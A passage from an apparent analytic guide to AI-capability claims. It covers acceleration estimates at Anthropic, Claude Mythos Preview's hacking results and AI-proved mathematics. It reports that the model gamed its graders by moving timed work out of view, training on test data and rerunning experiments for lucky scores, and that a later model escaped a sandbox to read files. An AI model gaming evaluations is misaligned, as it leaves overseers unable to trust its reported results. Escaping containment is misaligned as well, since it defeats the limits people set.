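GPT-5 Pro's score was low for its date, so placing the break there makes the earlier slope too shallow and the later one too steep. The choice of break had an even larger effect on estimates for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An analyst who tries every date and reports the most dramatic result will usually find an acceleration. It is better to fix the date in advance for an independent reason, such as the month when a company's researchers received a new tool, or to report the results for every plausible date.

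Slopes that depend on a single new model are less reliable still. The record rose 30 points a year between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out four weeks apart, and 6 points a year between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, a few months later. We can't infer much about the trend from either rate. When a new model is above the trend line, only later models can show whether it was a one-off gain or the start of a steeper trend.

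More frequent releases can also be mistaken for faster progress. Up to December 2025, a new model set the ECI record every 57 days on average, and over the next six months that interval fell to 45 days. As the table shows, the rate in points per year hardly changed, because each new record raised the score by less. To guard against this error, Epoch AI repeated its April study with scores interpolated for every day between releases, and its main conclusions held.

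A gap between releases can instead look like a slowdown. Epoch AI's September data contain no new record after Claude Fable 5 in June, and by the end of August the trend line was 2.5 points above that model's score. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 later brought the record back up to where the line stood in late September.

Companies can also raise the public record by shortening the wait before release. If they used to hold finished models for six months and now hold them for two, the record jumps by four months of progress even though research is no faster. The jump happens once, so a forecaster shouldn't extrapolate it.

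Trends are also harder to compare when the measure has changed. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons now double every 3.6 months, which looks 1.8 times as fast as the older estimate of 196 days. But the new estimate uses a larger set of tasks, and the older one averages over years before reasoning models existed. The ECI trend since September 2024, 14 points a year, is a fairer comparison. If five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, that trend implies a doubling every 4.3 months. The new estimate is only about 1.2 times as fast, although the conversion from points to doublings may have drifted.

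### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for a further acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR published its conclusions on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

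METR relied partly on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
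| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers chance variation under one method of analysis. The range in the third row shows how much the estimate varies with the method, and a value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks, a condition AP (2026) omitted when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

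METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make it misleading to compare its models with theirs.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress sped up or jumped once, when it introduced the larger Claude Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a single jump. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and that including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

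The trend may still have both jumped and steepened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and this also matched the data well. dprkay doesn't rule out a single straight line, because the error bars are large. The difference between 1.9 and 1.63 is modest for a forecast, since a year at the new rate would bring about 23 months of progress at the old rate in the first case and about 20 in the second.

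#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, and if progress is now twice as fast, it would have become only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it is very unsure of the 80% figure and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's share. Hiring may be one of the other factors. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them considered it the most important.

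The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause for Anthropic's recent speedup in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The rate for the industry as a whole hasn't doubled twice, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because they weren't good enough then.

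Epoch AI's public scores fit part of this account. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Anthropic model that Epoch AI classes as a reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor from four months earlier. Anthropic had begun to benefit from reasoning well before its scores began rising faster. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have greatly expanded its reasoning training later in 2025.

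#### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't settle whether the trend has changed, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

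A forecaster should therefore treat the 80% figure as the judgment of well-informed outsiders rather than a result anyone can check. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer there. The 1.9 figure is easier to examine because METR published the graph behind it, but Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

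The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress. That value is inside METR's confidence interval, so the AECI data alone can't show whether Anthropic has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

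Later models should help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic has only caught up with a training method that OpenAI adopted earlier, its scores should keep rising at about the new rate. If AI is speeding up the research, the rate should increase again as Anthropic's models improve, unless something else slows the work. A forecaster can write down both predictions now, with the measure and the dates, and compare them with the next few models' scores.

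## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public, largely because the model was so good at hacking. Selected companies and open-source maintainers got access under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Everyone else had to judge the announcement from Anthropic's own tests and from whatever outside testers and partners chose to publish.

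### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model contains all three kinds of claim. The level claims drew the most attention. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and could turn many of them into working attacks. Anthropic also reported that the model scored much higher than its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on tests of many other abilities.

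Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers working without much help from AI. It also wrote that its rate of improvement had risen in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, and that it didn't know whether this would continue. Some of the discussion that followed was less cautious about this trend.

### Exploiting flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it, which means working out how to make the flaw do damage. Anthropic announced a leap in both skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, finds much better evidence for a leap in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

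In one of its own tests, Anthropic used a set of crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 of the Firefox web browser. The underlying flaws had since been fixed. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave each model five attempts per category to build an exploit. The test passes the first check because all the models started from the same crashes. But finding flaws and exploiting them need separate verdicts, since the older model had already found the crashes and the test measured only exploitation.

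Mythos Preview succeeded far more often than Opus 4.6. But nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts provided much less information than 250 independent ones would have. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those flaws, and Mythos Preview still led. It could exploit four different flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it is better evidence of the models' relative skill than of their ability to break into ordinary users' computers.

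The second and third checks show that some of the other gains are smaller than reported. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in real software, Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's score was later revised to 74%, which cut the lead from 16 points to 9.

The older model's performance also depended on its tools, so some of the apparent gap between the two models may be a difference in elicitation. In a test of speeding up a piece of code, Mythos Preview made it run 399 times as fast and Opus 4.6 made it run 190 times as fast, both with the same standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times. This was a single task unrelated to hacking, and Anthropic gave no result for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold.

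To measure the size of the jump, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, into a version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The evidence for a real advance in exploitation is therefore strong, but the size of the advance is uncertain.

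### Two versions and too many easy tests

Mythos Preview existed in two versions, which Epoch AI says explains much of the disagreement over whether GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking. Some testers had received an early snapshot, which was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while Glasswing partners got a much stronger version in April. On Cooling Tower, a simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for testing, the April version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

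The other source of confusion was benchmark saturation. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each. Its difference from GPT-5.5 became clear only on harder benchmarks.

METR's time horizon estimate hit the same ceiling. It was at least 16 hours, about where METR's tasks stopped giving reliable estimates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's other scores to extrapolate a horizon of about 40 hours, but noted that the longest task in the suite took only 30 hours. Because nobody measured the 40-hour figure, a forecaster should record "at least 16" and leave the 40 out of any trend line.

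Some possible errors came from the model's own behaviour. In one research test, it moved the calculation outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic caught these cases and excluded them from the scores. During ordinary work, the model also ran about 160 experiments that mostly repeated identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance. This is the best-of-many-trials problem from the third check, with the AI system doing the selecting. Outside testers who look only at final scores would miss all three behaviours.

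Corrections can also increase a new model's measured lead. In another of Anthropic's tests, the task is to make a small language model train faster, and the score is the speedup. In April, Mythos Preview's speedup was 51.9 and Opus 4.6's was 34, a ratio of about 1.5. Anthropic then discovered that the results depended on which type of processor each run happened to get. When all runs used the same type, the speedups were 60.8 and 30.8, a ratio of about 2.0.

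### Finding flaws

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws looked dramatic at first. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by 21 notable organizations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives about 1,500 for June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the model's release.

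But spending on the search had jumped at the same time. Anthropic had offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Suppose a company used to find 40 flaws a month by spending $10,000 on AI searches, and now finds 140 by spending $100,000. The count has risen 3.5-fold, but each flaw costs almost three times as much to find. The extra flaws might come from a better model working on harder cases, or from an equally good model working for longer. To tell the difference, someone would have to run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

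Partners' reports don't settle the matter either. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was describing OpenAI's models as well. Epoch AI cautions against treating the partners as neutral because they received free credits.

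#### The small-model test

The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This would undermine the level claim if the small models had done the same task, but AISLE gave them the relevant passages of code, and recognizing a flaw in a supplied passage is easier than finding it in a whole codebase.

In a hypothetical program of 10,000 passages, five contain a serious flaw. Models A and B both flag 80% of the flawed passages, but A also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, while B wrongly flags only 0.1%.

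| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score when shown only the flawed passages | 80% | 80% |
| Real flaws reported across the whole program | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms across the whole program | about 500 | about 10 |

The models tie on the first test, but a programmer using model A would have to check about 500 reports to find four real flaws. Choosing the passage for the models also removes part of the work, since a flaw may depend on code in several files. Mythos Preview didn't have that hint, so by Cotler and colleagues' rule, the test overstates the small models' ability.

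AISLE's result is still evidence that understanding these flaws doesn't require a frontier model. A small model is also cheap enough to run on every passage, and anyone with a quick way to discard the false alarms could use it to search a whole program. A fair test would give the small models the complete code and the same budget as Mythos Preview, then count real flaws and false alarms.

#### The curl result

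The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tested Mythos Preview on their complete code. The model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

This comparison is fairer than AISLE's, but curl is one of the most thoroughly audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. When few flaws are left, even an excellent tool will find almost nothing more than a good one, so curl is much like a saturated benchmark. The result is evidence that earlier tools were already good, and it weakens any claim that Mythos Preview finds serious flaws that other tools all miss. It provides little evidence of how quickly the model would find flaws in less carefully checked software.

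Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Its skill at exploitation helps here, because building an exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. The closest to a direct test was Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz benchmark, in which models must find flaws and then trigger or exploit them. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. That is a solid lead, but the score combines skill at finding flaws with skill at triggering or exploiting them.

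### Was human research the reason?

Anthropic based its attribution claim mainly on interviews with the people involved, and it kept the details secret because they would help competitors. It gave outside reviewers more information, but the public can't run an ablation or even learn which methods were new.

Size may also explain Mythos Preview's lead. Todd notes that the model cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also attributes the lead to its extra size. Both explanations could be true, since human research may have made the larger model work. But they lead to different forecasts, because a company can't keep making its models five times larger every few months.

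The part of the claim that outsiders can partly check is that AI assistance wasn't responsible. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Faster work by people doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need compute. A simple formula for this is

speedup in progress = (gain in productivity)^e

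where e is below 1. Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported, or about 40. That implies an e of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Todd is more sceptical of the staff's estimate but assumes a stronger link. He thinks the true gain was probably about 1.6 and that it would speed up progress by a factor of 1.2, which implies an e of about 0.39. With that value, a fourfold gain would give 1.7.

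Both results are below 2, and both overstate the help that went into building Mythos Preview, because that help came from earlier models. In February, Anthropic's researchers estimated the median gain from Opus 4.6 at a factor of 2. Depending on e, that would speed up progress by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, which adds less than three weeks of progress over two months. So even if the staff's estimates were right, AI assistance was too small to explain the jump.

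Anthropic also followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

### One jump or a faster trend

Anthropic measured the trend with the AECI, its version of Epoch AI's index. It fitted one line to its record-setting models before a chosen break and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which of the previous three models it used as the break.

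| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The range is wide because the later slope depends mostly on a single high score. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through Opus 4.6, which rises by 13.6 points a year. If those extra points accumulated over the two months since Opus 4.6, they add about 35 points a year to the slope, and the ratio is 3.6. If they accumulated over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, they add about 15 points a year, and the ratio is 2.1. Anthropic's ratios differ somewhat because it refitted both lines, but its range is wide for the same reason. A one-off gain would also produce a ratio well above 1, so the ratio can't distinguish a jump from a faster trend.

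At 13.6 points a year, the 5.8 points amount to about five months of progress. The error bars were wide because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough for the model. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

For the industry as a whole, the jump may have been smaller. Todd reports that when outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale, Mythos Preview was roughly on trend. The conversion was approximate, but it suggests that part of the jump was Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

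#### What Opus 4.7 added

Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and acknowledged that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the old line on the AECI, which put it less than four weeks ahead. If Anthropic had found a way to improve all its models faster, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. Its score makes it more likely that Mythos Preview's gain was a one-off, perhaps from a larger model.

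Two other possibilities remain open. A new method might help only at large scale, in which case it would improve the whole Mythos line but do little for the smaller Opus models. Mythos Preview might also speed up later research. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version only since 24 February, so their work with it had hardly any time to affect Opus 4.7.

#### What the next models added

Mythos 5 followed on 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview. The three slopes give very different predictions for the gain over that period:

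- 2.3 points at the old rate of 13.6 a year
- 5.0 points at 28.8 a year
- 11.6 points at 67.4 a year

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives scores of 161.3 for Mythos 5 and 158.9 for Mythos Preview, a gain of 2.4 points. This gain almost rules out the steepest slope, but it is weaker evidence against the middle one because each score had a margin of error of several points. When Anthropic re-estimated all the scores in September, Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points.

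The next model's results supported the same conclusion. In the September data, Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5, while the old rate predicted 3.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 calls the April jump "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

That conclusion rested on released models. METR's later work inside Anthropic included unreleased models, and it makes it likely that the slope rose as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result as an acceleration of about 1.9 times. A forecaster who in June called the jump a one-off gain was right on the evidence then available, but would have been wrong to consider the question settled.

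### Releases and incidents since June

Results from later models have strengthened the claim about exploitation. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, and Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 on Anthropic's tests. An early snapshot of Mythos Preview had failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs safely. An outside tester later saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The two sandboxes may not have been equally secure, and Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. dprkay notes a breach of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, during tests with ExploitGym, one of the harder exploitation benchmarks.

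Anthropic now treats the two skills differently. Any user of Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, can search source code for flaws, but its safeguards aim to block potentially harmful offensive work. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that flaw-finding improved again in November. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

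Counts of real attacks are a poor test of the April claims. Anthropic restricts access to the Mythos models, and the public Fable models pass most hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a low count could mean that the safeguards worked. Attackers could also drive the count up by using other companies' models.

| Claim | Verdict in June 2026 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level: much better at exploiting flaws | Well supported. About seven months ahead of trend, and probably at least three. | Well supported. Later Mythos models are better still. |
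| Level: much better at finding flaws | Unclear. Disclosures and spending rose together. The evidence for fewer false alarms was better. | Probably better, by an unknown amount. The public evidence still lacks a comparison at equal budgets. |
| Attribution: human research, not AI assistance | AI assistance was too small to explain the jump. Human research was plausible but impossible to check, and extra size probably contributed. | Much the same. METR suspects that the staff's productivity estimates were too high, which further weakens the case for AI assistance. |
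| Trend: Anthropic's progress has sped up | More likely a one-off gain of about five months than a lasting change. | A one-off gain, probably combined with a steeper trend. |

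## Real advances that were dismissed

The checks described so far usually make an announced gain smaller, and a forecaster who has applied them many times may start to expect every gain to disappear. Lin's criticism of the neural search models of 2018 was right, but he recanted a year later. AI mathematics changed even faster. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced solutions to ten open problems that turned out to have published answers. Within three months, an AI model had solved a similar problem with no known answer, and by November 2026 AI systems had settled some of the most famous questions in mathematics.

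### From published answers to new proofs

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke credited GPT-5 with ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him explaining that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers, and Weil deleted his post.

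The level claim was therefore false, but some commentators drew a much broader conclusion. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". She was right that the model had found its answers online, but all ten problems had published answers, so the episode provided no evidence about what GPT-5 could do without one. A forecaster should have disregarded the ten solutions, trusted OpenAI's announcements a little less, and left the forecast for AI mathematics unchanged.

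The next claims came from two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how they posted an AI proof of Erdős problem 333 on Christmas morning and suggested it was the first of its kind. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. On 4 January they had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Anyone who dismissed the January claim because of the Christmas mistake would have missed a real advance.

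AI still found old solutions more often than new ones. In a paper that same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using Gemini on 700 problems listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Bloom's collection contains 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, and Epoch AI has since built a benchmark from it to make claims about these problems more rigorous.

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about a much more important question, the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, but the model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, which no one had successfully applied to the problem. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, where Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have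 recommended the proof to a top journal without hesitation. Other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which they could hardly have done if the model had only repackaged known work.

| Announced | Problem | Earlier answer? | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ten Erdős problems | Yes | Bloom |
| 25 December 2025 | Erdős problem 333 | Yes, from 1977 | A user of Bloom's site |
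| 4 January 2026 | Erdős problem 728 | None found | Aristotle, an AI tool for certifying proofs |
| 20 May 2026 | Unit distance | No | Nine mathematicians |
| 26 October 2026 | Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | No, but the proof relies on earlier work | A proof checker and a committee of five experts |
| 6 November 2026 | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | No | A proof checker and outside specialists |
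| 23 November 2026 | VP ≠ VNP | No | A proof checker, for each of two proofs |

### Why the later claims were credible

By November 2026 there was little chance that someone would find the answer in a forgotten paper, because specialists had worked on these problems for years and knew they were open.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a statement about polynomials. If it is true, quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than classical ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) announced a proof by the startup Physical Superintelligence, which had used a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that some researchers had organized their whole careers around the conjecture. In 2019 he had written about an attempted proof that turned out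 to be wrong.

VP ≠ VNP had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's lower bound grows as exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI's as exp(c·(log n)^(5/4)), both faster than any polynomial. The techniques looked similar to him, so the two proofs may not be fully independent evidence, but they make it unlikely that only one company's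 models can do such work.

Most of these results also came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. One reader replied with a link suggesting that a person might have proved the hypothesis months earlier. An earlier human proof would change who was first, but it would undermine the claim about AI's level of capability only if the models had seen it.

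Lean doesn't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one in the announcement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n ≥ 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but a mistake that weakened the statement could make a hard theorem easy to prove.

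In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said the code proved more than that. A forecaster can treat the corollary as proved and wait for other evidence on the conjecture.

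People therefore still have to read the statement, and for Yang–Mills theory this was the hardest part. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's system proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee that reviewed the proof explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

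Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. The level claim still holds, since no person or machine had finished the proof before, but the attribution claim is weaker because some of the credit belongs to the people who did the earlier work. Attribution is also uncertain for the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, because Aaronson doesn't know how much of it came from Anthropic's model and how much from the software that Physical Superintelligence built around the model.

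Strong evidence didn't prevent bad readings in either direction. Aaronson expected people to reject the VP ≠ VNP proofs because of unused Lean code or small differences between the Lean and written versions. Unused code doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but a difference in the main theorem might, as Xena's count shows. A forecaster should therefore ask critics exactly where the versions differ. In the other direction, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers that the Aaronson–Ambainis proof had killed "the dream of quantum supremacy". The proof rules out one kind of quantum speedup, which Aaronson and most of his colleagues hadn't expected to exist.

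### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

AI experts and skilled forecasters have also underestimated progress when no one had made a false claim. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely it was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave an average of 2.3%, and AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Events with a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times, so this surprise alone wouldn't prove much, but the same groups had also underestimated AI scores on several benchmarks.

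Cotra had better data for her January 2026 forecast. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she predicted 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Seven weeks later, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, well above that range.

Going from 24 hours to 100 takes about two doublings, or 13 months at the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, so her new forecast was more than a year ahead of her old one. It also implied that horizons would double about every 3.5 months after Opus 4.6, close to METR's later estimate of 3.6 months. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave too much weight to the slower years, though it had looked like the neutral choice in January.

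Another forecast proved too cautious within a few months. *Think Fast* measured time horizons for models that must answer immediately, without writing out any working. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

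That estimate is shaky because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 benchmarks. Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of two and a half hours. Adding ten invented benchmarks with very long tasks, all of which Astra was assumed to fail, lowered it to 19 minutes, and leaving out the saturated benchmarks gave about 9 minutes. The raw scores are better evidence of a large improvement. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for example, GPT-5.5 got 1% right and Astra got 55%, though the researchers used a different prompt for Astra.

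Other forecasts have predicted progress too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Five years later, radiologists were still reading scans. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. By autumn this was true of some teams at Anthropic but not of programming in general.

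Both of those forecasts were about whole occupations, while the forecasts that proved too slow were about well-defined tests. This fits the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal records. But people remember spectacular failures, so we can't tell from a handful of famous ones how often each error occurs.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported results that seemed to show a basic limit of reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river.

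On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models. On moderately hard ones, reasoning models did better. Beyond some level of difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds collapsed to zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached that point, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers.

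Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which originally listed the AI model Claude Opus as an author. The first of his two main objections concerned length. A tower of N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move within 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table assumes ten tokens per move and also shows the chance of a perfect solution if each move is right 99.9% of the time.

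| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

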